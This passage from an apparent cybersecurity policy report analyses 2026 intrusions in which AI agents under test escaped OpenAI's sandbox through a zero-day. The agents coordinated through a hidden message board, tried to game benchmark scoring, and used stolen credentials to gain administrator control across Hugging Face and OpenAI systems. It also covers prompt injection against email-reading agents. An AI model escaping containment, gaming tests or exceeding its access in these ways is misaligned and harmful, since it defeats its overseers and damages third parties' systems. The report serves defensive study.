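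The known cases may also be unrepresentative. An agent that sends 200,000 requests in a day is much easier to find afterwards than one that sends a few well-chosen requests, and an operator who leaves a server open is probably less careful than most intelligence services. Undetected agents could be considerably better at breaking in than these were.

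## Intrusions in which AI agents moved deeper into a network

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Within 13 hours of first running code there, they had administrator access in several parts of its internal network. People also use AI agents to break into networks on purpose. CISA says it has responded to "numerous" incidents of this kind, some at federal civilian agencies, but it hasn't published an account of any of them. Most of what is known about how agents behave after a real break-in therefore comes from the Hugging Face case.

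### How OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, the exploit-writing benchmark described earlier, with cyber safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another. According to OpenAI's technical report, most of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

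Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), traces the attack to impossible tasks. In an estimated 30–40% of ExploitGym's targets, the assigned flaw can't produce a working exploit. Agents with these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave one another messages on the server that supplied their software packages. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

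Hugging Face thought the agents were trying to steal the answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mostly trying to learn how the test was scored. The agents had already worked out how to generate the secret strings that prove success, but they believed a second check would catch them. OpenAI had never set up that check, so the agents could have submitted the strings.

On July 9, an agent got past OpenAI's network controls through a zero-day in the package server. Agents then took over an online test application that needed no login and worked from there. The next day, one of them found credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset. Early on July 11, it uploaded a malicious dataset that made a Hugging Face "worker", a program that processes uploaded data, reveal its own files, including credentials for internal systems. About 11 hours later, another agent used a second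 flaw to run code on a worker.

Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces Hugging Face's summary, which explains that the agents had no direct connection to the workers. They got in because the workers processed files from users. FedRAMP would call these flaws internet-reachable, but a list of machines that accept connections from the public internet could easily have missed the workers.

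No person chose Hugging Face as a target or directed the attack. OpenAI's staff set the benchmark tasks, turned off the safeguards and launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough computing time to run for days. A small criminal group might struggle to afford an attack on that scale.

### From one worker to several clusters

Hugging Face runs its programs on clusters, groups of machines managed together. The first worker ran in a restricted part of one machine. An agent used the worker's existing access to the cluster's management functions to gain administrator rights over the whole machine. It then read a stored credential for the tool that controls access to the clusters, which listed about 54 destinations.

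By early on July 12, agents could create programs with full control of the underlying machine in a connected cluster. They collected credentials for Hugging Face's remote-access network (VPN), cloud accounts, code repositories and staff messaging system. With the VPN credentials, they connected an outside machine to the private network and got past the restrictions around the company's code. They downloaded four private repositories. They also changed a private repository, but the change never went into a release.

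| Stage | What the agents mainly relied on |
|---|---|
| Getting from OpenAI's test environment to the internet | A zero-day in the package server |
| Using Hugging Face accounts | Credentials left in a public dataset |
| Reading files and running code on a worker | Flaws in how Hugging Face processed datasets |
| Controlling the whole machine | Access the worker already had |
| Reaching other clusters | A stored credential for the access tool |
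| Reaching private code | VPN credentials and an authentication key |

The agents used software flaws to get onto the workers, but the main steps after that relied on credentials and permissions, so faster patching inside Hugging Face's network would probably not have stopped them. CISA's red team moved through a civilian agency in much the same way in 2023. An excessive permission is also a vulnerability in the broad sense, but the network's owner has to find and change it because no vendor will issue a patch.

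Tighter permissions stopped at least one agent. The agent, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, took over a different worker and obtained a temporary credential for the worker's machine. It could use the credential to read information about that machine, but the cluster rejected its requests for wider listings and stored secrets.

OpenAI says agents ran code on 41 workers. According to the summary on Schneier on Security, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently all connected to cyber benchmarks. The number is probably small more because of what the agents were looking for than because of what they could reach, and a spy with the same access would have had little reason to stop at five datasets.

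### What stopped the attack

The attack had largely stopped before Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on July 13. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, many of the agents stopped running at once, including all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified. The researchers think something outside the agents shut them down, but don't know what. The last action Hugging Face recovered came about 46 hours after an agent first ran code on a worker.

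Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion, which took place over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which presumably didn't happen in July.

The investigators tried to use commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours what it said would usually take days. An agency that plans to use a commercial model during an attack should check beforehand that the model's safety filters won't block this kind of material.

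OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop its agents. On June 27, a monitoring tool detected them scanning the research network, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On July 5, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the package server. OpenAI took that server offline, blocked the paths the agents had used and resumed testing on July 7. Two days later, an agent got out through a different flaw. OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the break-in until July 20, four days after Hugging Face made it public.

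The accounts agree on the main events, but all come from parties with some conflict of interest. Hugging Face needs its customers' trust, and OpenAI has an interest in presenting the attack as a testing accident that it has since dealt with. METR took no payment, but its investigators used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. OpenAI also set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information. The investigators relied on the two companies for some technical details and did not assess how far the compromise spread. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read the transcripts.

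One good cross-check is that when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the intrusion.

### A second break-in, at OpenAI

Agents also broke out into OpenAI's own network on July 19. In one test run, they noticed that the machine they were running on had a recently published flaw in the Linux kernel. They adapted a public exploit to that machine and gained administrator rights, which let them move through connected systems. Unlike the movement inside Hugging Face, this attack depended on an unpatched flaw in an internal machine. It is a real-world example of the kind of local exploit that models wrote in the software tests.

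On the same day, agents running on a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the package server. They used it to create an administrator credential and take control of a cluster. If stolen keys still work, other attackers can use them even after the original intruder is removed.

These agents also created load balancers, which pass traffic from the internet to machines behind them. OpenAI says this potentially exposed a limited part of its internal infrastructure. An intruder with enough control can therefore make an internal system reachable from the internet, and an agency that sets its patching deadlines from last month's list of exposed systems would miss the change. OpenAI is the only source for the July 19 events, which fell outside METR's investigation.

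Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have said that their models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) describes three incidents that Anthropic reported. The prompt described the test environment as an offline simulation, but the environment, which another company ran, had live internet access. Siddik treats both Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports as preliminary because they come from organisations involved in the incidents.

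### Attackers who use AI agents after breaking in

In a case from May 2026, an attacker got from a public web tool to an internal database in under an hour. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* summarises the security company Sysdig's account of the case. The attacker exploited a known flaw in a Marimo notebook, a browser tool for writing and running Python code, and took two cloud credentials from the machine. The attacker used them to get a login key from a store of secrets, then copied data from the database.

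Sysdig calls everything after the initial exploit "AI-agent-led". Somebody presumably chose the goal, and it's unclear whether a person or an agent carried out the first step. Sysdig sells cloud security and benefits from publicity about new threats, but the route it describes is ordinary. Apart from the flaw in the notebook, the attack relied on credentials, as did most of the movement inside Hugging Face.

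Canadian officials have dealt with attacks that were nearly as fast. Greig (2026) reports in *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* that some took less than three hours to go from choosing a target to gaining privileged access to its cloud systems. Greig also reports that Google has seen attackers use Cairn, the program behind the university attacks, against US aerospace companies. Microsoft has evidence that prominent Chinese state-backed groups are using a similar program called Artex.

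The FBI says that Artex lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks on several targets at once. State-backed groups use it, which suggests that it helps skilled attackers too. These groups could probably have moved through many of these networks by hand, so the main gain for them may be that they can attack more networks in the same time. Google and Microsoft both sell security services. None of these brief descriptions separates what the agents did inside a victim's network from what their operators did.

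### What CISA disclosed in December

CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert dated November 30 and emailed to subscribers the next day, confirms that attackers have used programs like these against the US government. It names Artex, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI. By November, CISA had "observed and responded to numerous incidents" at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. (The alert refers to "super intelligence" agents, but what it describes is language models automating stages of an attack.)

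The alert doesn't say how the attackers got in, whether they moved beyond the first machine or what they took. It advises organisations to rehearse for attacks on public-facing systems, compromised identities, abuse of the permissions that programs use to communicate, and exposed credentials. CISA may have seen attackers use these methods, or it may just consider them sensible to prepare for.

A CISA spokesperson wouldn't tell Greig how many federal agencies were affected. Greig lists recent breaches at the Departments of Defense, Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture, and at the CIA, the FBI and the federal courts, but doesn't say that AI agents caused any of them, so the list doesn't show which agencies were affected.

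CISA says these programs increase the speed and scale of attacks but don't change the attackers' methods or the vulnerabilities they target. This may well be true of the incidents it handled, and the Hugging Face agents also moved around by familiar methods. It isn't true of every attack, because Cairn's agents found and used a new flaw in MONAI Label. The claim also supports CISA's existing advice, including BOD 26-04, since it implies that agencies need to follow that advice faster rather than replace it, though this doesn't make the claim wrong.

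### Which step each defence interrupts

CISA's first recommendations are meant to keep attackers from getting into a network: organisations should take systems off the internet where they can, patch promptly and use login methods that phishing can't defeat. These measures would have only partly helped Hugging Face, because its service has to accept files from users and the agents mostly used credentials issued to programs, which usually don't require a second login step.

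Limiting permissions makes it harder to turn a foothold into wider control. CISA says that public-facing devices, and the accounts that programs use, should be able to reach only the internal resources they need. At Hugging Face, a worker limited in this way could have processed a dataset but couldn't have read the credential for the clusters' access tool. Permission refusals stopped the GPT-5.6 Sol agent, although other agents on the same network found accounts with wider access.

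Segmentation interrupts lateral movement by blocking connections between parts of a network. eSecurityPlanet's *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* quotes Benny Lakunishok, the head of Zero Networks, as saying "the initial compromise wasn’t the breach. The breach was what happened next." His company sells segmentation products, but the record supports his point, since the agents did most of the damage after taking control of a worker.

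Segmenting a network does not stop an intruder who finds a credential for crossing between segments, as the agents did with Hugging Face's VPN. An intruder can also cross through a permitted connection. When OpenAI's controls blocked an agent from reaching the internet directly, the agent went through the package server, which it was allowed to use. An agency that segments its network therefore also has to keep credentials for one segment out of the others and secure the servers that connect them.

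CISA's detection advice should help at any stage after the break-in. The agency recommends sending logs to a separate, protected system and watching for disabled security tools, unusual outgoing traffic and sudden bursts of activity. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 7,677 reconstructed actions by the Hugging Face agents for July 11, an average of one every 11 seconds. Outgoing traffic would have been harder to judge than the volume of activity, because the workers collected their instructions from a dataset on Hugging Face's own public site.

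### Approving containment in advance

A defender can keep an intruder away from a target only if

time to detect + time to approve + time to act < time the intruder needs

Suppose an agency takes half an hour to notice an intruder, four hours to get permission to disconnect a system and half an hour to do it. It would need five hours in all. That is fast enough for an attack that takes 13 hours, as the movement through Hugging Face did, but not for one that takes three, as in Canada. With permission in advance, the agency would need only one hour. It would stop the three-hour attack but would probably still be too late for the one that began at the Marimo notebook. (The Canadian clock started when the attacker chose a target, so the time available after the foothold was shorter still.)

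CISA tells organisations to designate people who can carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions". *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) presents this advance authorisation as central to the guidance. Staff would still decide when to act, but wouldn't have to find a senior official at night or at the weekend. The day after the alert, FBI Director Kash Patel promoted Countershift, the bureau's own six-step programme. It is also meant to speed up responses and the reporting of intrusions, according to *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026).

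Advance approval doesn't help if staff misjudge an alert. OpenAI's responders investigated the June 27 alert and linked it to the right test, but the on-call staff let the test continue. The civilian agency that intruders entered in 2024 missed an early alert.

False alarms are the main argument against approving drastic measures in advance. If an agency had 100 serious alarms a year, two of them real, and disconnected a public benefits system for four hours each time, the false alarms would cause 392 hours of needless disruption. Isolating one employee's computer for the same periods would disrupt far less work. Advance approval is therefore easiest to justify for small, reversible actions, such as cancelling one credential or disconnecting one machine.

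Small defensive actions may not be enough against a large group of agents. At Hugging Face, agents shared the credentials and methods they found, so another agent could continue when one was blocked. After the July 19 break-in, OpenAI's responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disable 311 repositories they had used to exchange messages. An agency facing a group like that might need permission to disconnect a whole section of its network, and would have to decide in advance which services it could do without.

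## How attackers get inside networks and what federal records show

Keeping a system off the internet protects it only as long as attackers have trouble getting into the network around it. Breach records are the best evidence of how they get in, though few recorded intrusions are known to have involved AI agents. In two large collections of records covering 2025, about a third of intrusions began with an exploited flaw. Many of the others began with a deceived employee, a stolen password or access passed on by an earlier intruder. The records include only break-ins that succeeded and were noticed, so they are much better evidence of how attackers reach internal systems than of how often they do.

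### How intrusions begin

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries between November 2024 and October 2025, using cases from almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police forces and insurers. Verizon counts a case as a breach only if data definitely reached someone unauthorised. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, based *M-Trends 2026* on more than 500,000 hours of its own investigations in 2025.

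| How the attacker got in | Verizon, all breaches | Verizon, government | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaw | 31% | 40% | 32% |
| Phishing | 16% | 20% | 6% (email only) |
| Live deception, often by phone | 6% | – | 11% |
| Stolen credentials | 13% | 8% | 9% |
| Access from an earlier intruder | – | – | 10% |
| Malicious or compromised website | – | – | 8% |
| Insider | – | – | 6% |
| Supplier | – | – | 5% |
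| Other | – | – | 13% |

(A dash means that there is no comparable figure. The first column leaves out accidental errors and misuse by insiders, and the last covers only cases in which the investigators could tell how the attacker got in.)

The sources' figures for phishing are 16% and 6%, but they are closer, at 22% and 17%, if phone calls and other live deception are included. Cisco Talos' *IR Trends Q1 2026* (2026), however, found that phishing was the most common way attackers got in during the first quarter of 2026, when public administration was among the most targeted sectors in its data for the third quarter in a row.

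Exploited flaws rose from 20% to 31% of Verizon's cases in a year, but some of the increase may come from how the company collects data. It now gathers more cases in bulk from large extortion and espionage campaigns. A gang that uses one flaw against hundreds of companies adds hundreds of cases to the total. Stolen credentials fell from 22% to 13%, but three percentage points of that drop come from the addition of a category for live deception.

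The three flaws that Mandiant saw attackers exploit most often were all in internet-facing business software: SAP NetWeaver, Oracle E-Business Suite and Microsoft SharePoint. Organisations use these products internally, for finance, operations and documents, but the systems can still be open to the internet. All three flaws were zero-days when attackers first used them. At least four groups probably exploited the SAP flaw before SAP issued a patch in April 2025, and six more did so afterwards. Prompt patching could have stopped the later six, but stopping the first four would have required keeping the server off the internet or blocking the attack in some other way.

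### What the records leave out

Tony Martin-Vegue, a risk specialist who wrote an appendix to Verizon's report, warns readers not to treat its percentages as probabilities. An organisation enters the data only if an attack succeeds, someone detects it and a contributor learns of it. The 31% is therefore a share of known breaches. It does not measure the chance that a particular agency will suffer one in a given year, which the formula's first term requires.

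The selection also favours attacks that victims notice. Ransomware appeared in 48% of the breaches, and its victims usually find out because the attacker demands money, whereas a spy who copies personnel records has reason to stay hidden. Verizon acknowledges that classified breaches are less likely to enter its data, so the records are probably weakest on the intrusions that matter most to national security. Mandiant reports that intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before, but that figure excludes intruders who haven't been found.

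The government column covers public bodies of every kind in many countries, not just US federal agencies, and relatively few contributors supplied its cases. State-affiliated attackers carried out about a third of the government breaches in which the type of attacker was known, more than twice their share in the full dataset.

Each method's share of breaches also can't show whether AI is making break-ins more common. Verizon worked with Anthropic to study 793 malicious users of Claude between March 2025 and February 2026. Of the break-in techniques these users sought help with, 44% involved phishing and 32% involved exploiting flaws. Since phishing's share of breaches had barely moved, Verizon's report suggests that AI may not be making phishing more successful. That inference is weak because all the shares would have stayed the same if AI had doubled the number of successful phishing attacks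 and of every other kind of break-in.

Both collections also end in 2025, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Mandiant doesn't consider the breaches of 2025 a direct result of AI. The figures are a baseline for judging the effect of newer models, and the exploit share could be quite different in next year's reports.

### Ways in that need no exposed flaw

A second login step stops many attackers who have only a password, but a persuasive caller can get around it. Mandiant describes a criminal group, UNC3944, that phoned help desks, pretended to be employees, and asked staff to reset passwords and change the settings for the second step. Such calls work just as well when the organisation's software is fully patched.

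Some attackers can use passwords exposed in earlier breaches, without having to deceive anyone. In the median organisation that Verizon's contributors scanned, 4% of accounts had a password known from an earlier breach. An attacker would still have to match the password to the right account and find somewhere to use it. MeriTalk's *Tracking Federal Cybersecurity Highlights From 2025* includes a warning from CISA and its foreign partners about BRICKSTORM, malware that gave attackers long-term access to government networks through stolen credentials for the accounts that programs use.

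Attacks through suppliers are harder to count. Verizon reports that 48% of breaches involved a third party, but that figure includes cases in which the attacker exploited a flaw in a product the victim had bought and was running itself. Most of the exploited flaws in the table are of that sort, so the 48% and the 31% overlap heavily. The 5% in Mandiant's column is closer to what most people mean by a supplier attack, since it covers intruders who broke into one organisation and used that access to reach another.

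The US Treasury suffered an attack of this narrower kind. According to Verizon, the Chinese state group Silk Typhoon exploited a flaw in a cloud-based support service, stole a security key belonging to the supplier, BeyondTrust, and used it to access Treasury workstations remotely. Because the exposed flaw was in the supplier's system, patching all of the department's own exposed machines would not have kept the attackers out.

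Insiders were responsible for 44% of the government breaches in Verizon's data, but a large share of these were accidents, such as a letter or email sent to the wrong person. A misaddressed tax letter doesn't give an attacker access to a network. Governments report many such accidents because they send a lot of mail and often have to disclose mistakes that a private company could keep to itself.

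Deliberate insiders are rarer, accounting for 6% of Mandiant's cases. Most of those cases involved North Korean IT workers who had gotten remote jobs under false identities. These workers seem to be mainly after the salary, but a contractor that hires one to work on an agency's software may give that person an account inside the network. Prioritizing patches by internet exposure does nothing to stop an attacker who starts there.

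Attackers also hand over their access to other groups. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the median time between one group's initial break-in and its handover to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. An intruder with no interest in an agency's records can therefore pass the access almost immediately to someone who does have an interest in them.

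### AI agents that agencies run themselves

An agency can give attackers another way into its network by giving an AI agent access to its internal systems. CISA, the NSA, the Australian Signals Directorate and the cyber security agencies of Britain, Canada and New Zealand address this problem in joint guidance, *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, which CISA (2026) announced on May 1.

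The simplest case is an agent that reads incoming email. An attacker can put instructions in a message that the model may then follow, a technique called prompt injection. The guidance gives the example of phishing emails that cause such an agent to download malware. The attack does not require an employee to make a mistake or the attacker to connect to the machine running the agent. Like the flaws in Hugging Face's workers, this vulnerability would probably count as internet-reachable under FedRAMP's test.

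An attacker's gains depend on the agent's permissions. In one scenario in the guidance, an organisation lets an agent handle purchasing and gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises a minor tool the agent uses inherits all of this access and can change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent made the changes. In another scenario, someone outside the IT department asks a software-update agent to install a patch and clear the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it to.

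Security specialists call this the "confused deputy" problem, in which a person with few rights gets a program with many rights to act on their behalf. Such an agent could raise both of the first two terms of the formula, because the malicious email provides the foothold and the agent's existing access may reach the target without lateral movement by the attacker.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend never granting AI agents "broad or unrestricted access" and using them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also recommend that each agent have its own identity, credentials that expire when the job is done and no ability to change its logs, and that a person approve any action with serious consequences. The limits on access seem more important than the choice of task, because even an agent with a low-risk job can have too much access. In the guidance's example,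 an agent that schedules meetings may be able to see everyone's meetings when it needs only one user's. The guidance uses hypothetical scenarios and doesn't count real attacks, so there is no way yet to tell how much this route adds to the others.

### How CISA's testers got past an internal barrier

CISA's 2023 test at a civilian agency, published in July 2024 under the name SILENTSHIELD, is a useful check on the breach statistics because the team needed two separate footholds. It entered the first group of servers through unpatched web software and the Windows network through a phishing email.

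If the agency had patched the web software on time, the team would have had to find another way into the servers behind the website, but it could still have taken the Windows network through phishing, which didn't depend on the flaw. If every employee had ignored the phishing emails, the Windows network might have stayed safe, but the team would still have compromised those servers. The barrier between the two networks delayed the team, but the delay didn't help the agency because it had noticed neither attack.

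CISA's two tests at critical infrastructure organisations, published in August 2026, are more recent but had similar results. Counting the civilian agency, the testers got a foothold without help at two of the three organisations, and once they had a foothold, they took over the main network at all three. Three cases are too few to give a reliable rate, and CISA may choose the most instructive tests to publish. Still, the results suggest that a skilled and patient team's chance of getting a foothold is well above the 0.1 in the illustrative table. A foreign intelligence service is such a team, while most criminals move on to an easier victim.

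### What federal incident counts can tell us

Federal agencies have to report their security incidents, so their records avoid some of the selection problems in the commercial data. Agencies reported 32,211 incidents in the year to September 2023, up 9.9% from 29,319 the year before. These figures come from the annual report to Congress by the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), as quoted in *OMB details increase in agency cyber incidents in fiscal 2023 FISMA report* (Livesay, 2024).

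The rise is less worrying than it looks. GovWin IQ's *Federal Cybersecurity Incident Metrics Indicate Opportunities* notes that OMB rated most of the additional incidents as "minor", meaning they were highly unlikely to affect national security or public safety. The total had been similar for years, and GovWin IQ's *OMB Cybersecurity Metrics Show Agencies Struggle to Report Effectively* gives 31,107 for fiscal 2018, 28,581 for 2019 and 30,819 for 2020. These counts predate the models that did well in the 2026 tests, so they can't show whether AI has since changed the trend.

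Not every incident gives an attacker a foothold, meaning working access to an internal machine, and the totals don't show how many do. An agency's chance of having at least one foothold in a year depends heavily on that number. If 100 agencies of equal size shared the 32,211 incidents evenly and footholds occurred at random, a rate of one foothold per 1,000 incidents would mean about 32 footholds a year across the government and a 28% chance that a given agency had at least one. A rate of one per 100 would mean about 322 footholds and a 96% chance.

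Either figure would fit the published totals, but a typical agency might go several years without an intruder under the first and should assume that one gets in every few months under the second. Agencies also vary greatly in size, and attackers probably gain far more footholds in a large department than in a small commission.

### Whether exposed flaws should come first

Patching exposed systems only deals with attackers who come through those systems, not those who deceive a person, for example by phoning the help desk. Many defenders would still put exposed flaws first because most attackers have to get past an exposed system or a person. That premise is nearly true, since even an intruder who takes over someone else's access depends on an earlier break-in.

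The government figures allow a rough estimate of the benefit. If 40% of footholds come from exploited flaws and an agency could prevent all of those, the chance of a foothold in the illustrative table would fall from 0.1 to 0.06, and the risk to the internal system from 1% to 0.6%. The real improvement would be smaller, because some attackers would try phishing instead.

Still, this is a good argument for nearly always fixing the exposed flaw before the internal one. In the same table, the exposed flaw carries a 20% risk and the internal one 1%. Fixing the exposed flaw removes the larger risk and also makes everything behind it a little harder to reach.

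Others argue that footholds are now so common that agencies should treat every internal flaw as reachable. CISA's tests support this view, and so does some of Verizon's data on what happens after a break-in. Verizon's contributors mapped the accounts and permissions in a set of organisations to see what an ordinary user's account could lead to. In 16% of the organisations, an attacker who started with such an account would have at least an 80% chance of taking over an important administrator account or system. These figures are calculated from maps of permissions, not records of attacks, and they don't show how well protected the other 84% are. But in the worst organisations, the second term of the formula is evidently close to 1.

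The risk from an internal flaw grows the longer it stays open, and agencies can leave such flaws open for years. Verizon found that 26% of organisations still had privilege escalation flaws dating from 2021. If the chance of an attacker gaining a foothold is 10% a year, and each year is independent, the chance of at least one foothold is about 0.4% over two weeks and 41% over five years. A short delay in patching an internal flaw therefore adds little risk, even if footholds are fairly common, but leaving it unpatched for several years is unwise even if they are rare.

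Intruders have seldom needed internal flaws, which weakens the case for treating every one as urgent. Verizon says that attackers exploited a flaw to gain greater rights in 9% of one set of incidents, but the same passage says that 83% of incidents involved no such exploit, which would imply 17%. On either figure, most intruders managed without one. Patches would help against only about 10% of the known techniques for gaining greater rights or stealing credentials, while tighter permissions would help against 65%. An agency would therefore misdirect its effort if it rushed to patch every internal server but left a password file on an open share.

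That could change as exploits become easier to write. Intruders may have relied on passwords partly because few people had the skill to write new exploits. The agents that broke into OpenAI's network in July 2026 used an unpatched Linux flaw on an internal machine. If AI makes such attacks routine, the 9% or 17% will rise, and patching internal machines will matter more than it has.

The most useful missing figure is the number of footholds attackers gain in each agency per year, where a foothold is working access to an internal machine. Agencies already classify incidents by method of attack in their reports. If they also recorded whether the attacker gained a foothold, OMB could publish that figure.

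## The federal patching rule that sets deadlines by exposure

BOD 26-04, a directive CISA issued on June 10, 2026, sets patching deadlines based partly on whether a machine is exposed to the internet. Depending on the flaw, taking a machine off the internet can extend the deadline for fixing it from 3 days to 60, or make no difference. Federal civilian agencies must meet the deadlines starting December 7, 2026.

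### Four questions and 16 combinations

An agency needs the answers to four yes-or-no questions about each vulnerability on each machine. In CERT/CC's guide, they are roughly:

- Can untrusted people reach the machine over a public network?
- Is the flaw in CISA's KEV catalog of exploited vulnerabilities?
- Can attackers reliably automate the attack, from finding targets to triggering the flaw?
- Does the exploit give total control of the software, or reveal everything on the system, rather than give partial control?

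CISA publishes answers to the last three questions, which concern the flaw itself. Each agency has to answer the first, because the same flaw may be on a public web server in one office and on an internal machine in another.

| In KEV? | Automatable? | Control | Deadline if internal | Deadline if exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Partial | Next upgrade | 60 days |
| No | No | Total | Next upgrade | 14 days |
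| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 14 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days + check |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days + check | 3 days + check |

"Next upgrade" means the machine's next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild. The check is a "forensic triage", a quick investigation of whether someone has already broken into the machine.

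Some published accounts of the rule are wrong. A KEV-listed flaw that gives total control gets 14 days on an internal machine unless attackers can automate the exploit, but Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) says it always gets three days and a forensic check. AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies* reports that Chris Butera, CISA's acting head of cybersecurity, told reporters that meeting any three of the four criteria triggers the three-day deadline. Paubox's *CISA orders agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws within three days* wrongly limits that deadline to flaws that meet all four. Netzer (2026), in *Understanding and Navigating the Requirements of CISA BOD 26-04*, gives the same 16 deadlines as CERT/CC.

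### How far exposure moves the deadline

If the other three answers stay fixed, exposing a machine to the internet shortens the deadline in six of the eight rows. The largest change between fixed deadlines is from 60 days to 3, for an automatable flaw that gives total control but isn't in the KEV catalog. A change from "next upgrade" to 14 days could be larger, since a major upgrade may be years away. Exposure doesn't change the deadline for the mildest KEV-listed flaws (14 days) or the most dangerous ones (3 days).

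A KEV listing alone sets a 14-day deadline, while exposure alone, or an exploit that attackers can automate, sets a 60-day deadline. If the only factor is that a flaw gives an attacker total control, the rule sets no fixed deadline. An agency can therefore put off fixing a flaw that would give an intruder full control of an internal personnel database, as long as the flaw isn't in the KEV catalog and attackers can't automate the exploit.

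Whether the gap between 3 and 60 days is sensible depends on how much riskier the exposed machine is. Suppose attackers are 20 times as likely to compromise the exposed machine on any given day, as in the starting row of the earlier table. The internal flaw could then stay open 20 times as long, or 60 days, for roughly the same total risk. If AI improved all three steps and the ratio fell to about 4, the matching internal deadline would be about 12 days. These ratios are invented, and CISA doesn't say it chose the deadlines this way, but they show how much a reasonable deadline depends on the chance of a foothold and the ease of moving around inside the network.

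Exposure under the rule depends on the machine, not the flaw, which has some odd results. A public web server counts as exposed even for a flaw that nobody can trigger from outside. The database behind the website in FedRAMP's example would probably count as internal. *BOD 26-04*, by runZero, a company that helps organisations find the machines on their networks, notes that people still disagree about what "publicly exposed" covers.

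A patching deadline changes when the facts behind it change, so an agency can get more time by removing a machine from the internet, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. Agencies have to identify and tag exposed machines continuously, but they confirm their lists of exposed addresses to CISA only once a quarter. The rule treats a machine as exposed if the agency doesn't know whether it is, according to the security company GuidePoint Security.

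### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In October 2026, two flaws in PHP, which most websites run on, caused alarm worldwide. The flaws, together called PHP2Shell, let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. gHale (2026) reports in *Patch PHP Vulnerabilities Now* that they affected every PHP installation that serves web requests. Fixes were available by October 21, when CISA had not yet seen anyone exploit the flaws. Greig (2026) reports in *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* that CISA added both to the KEV catalog on Monday, October 26, and gave agencies until that Thursday to fix them.

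This description is consistent with an exploit that attackers could automate and that gave total control. If so, under the full set of deadlines, a public website would have had three days from the start, and the KEV listing would only have added a forensic check. An internal web application would have had a 60-day deadline until the listing, and then a three-day deadline plus the check. Exposure would therefore have affected the deadline only in the first five days, before the listing.

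After the listing, taking a server off the internet would no longer have given an agency more time to patch it. Disconnecting the server would still have kept most attackers away, and CISA advised agencies to take PHP systems offline if they couldn't update them immediately.

CISA counts attempted as well as successful exploitation when it lists a flaw, so it doesn't have to wait for a confirmed victim. DiMolfetta (2026) reported on October 22, in *PHP flaws draw millions of hacking attempts amid global push for fixes*, that Cloudflare had already seen millions of attempts to exploit the PHP flaws.

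Successful attacks were harder to confirm. The security companies Sophos and Palo Alto Networks each announced one and then withdrew the claim, and on October 27 Greig still described successful exploitation as unconfirmed. The same day, Jones (2026) reported in *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* that it had been confirmed. A day later, Constantin (2026) quoted the researcher Marcus Hutchins in *PHP2Shell flaws exploited*, calling new evidence "by far the highest quality confirmation" of attacks.

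The dates also allow a rough test of the three-day deadline. Counting from October 21, an agency would have had to patch its public websites by October 24. Several experts had found ways to exploit the flaws by October 25, so three days would have been just enough unless attackers worked faster than the experts who published their results. But the directive's deadlines for unlisted flaws weren't yet in force, so the binding deadline was October 29, four days after the experts succeeded.

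Most website owners were slower. By October 27, they had patched more than 10 million of the 42 million PHP services that the scanning company Censys could see on the internet. Greig reports that nobody outside the government seems to know how many federal systems use PHP. Some non-federal sites run versions so old that their owners probably can't update them.

### An 11-year-old flaw that needs a foothold

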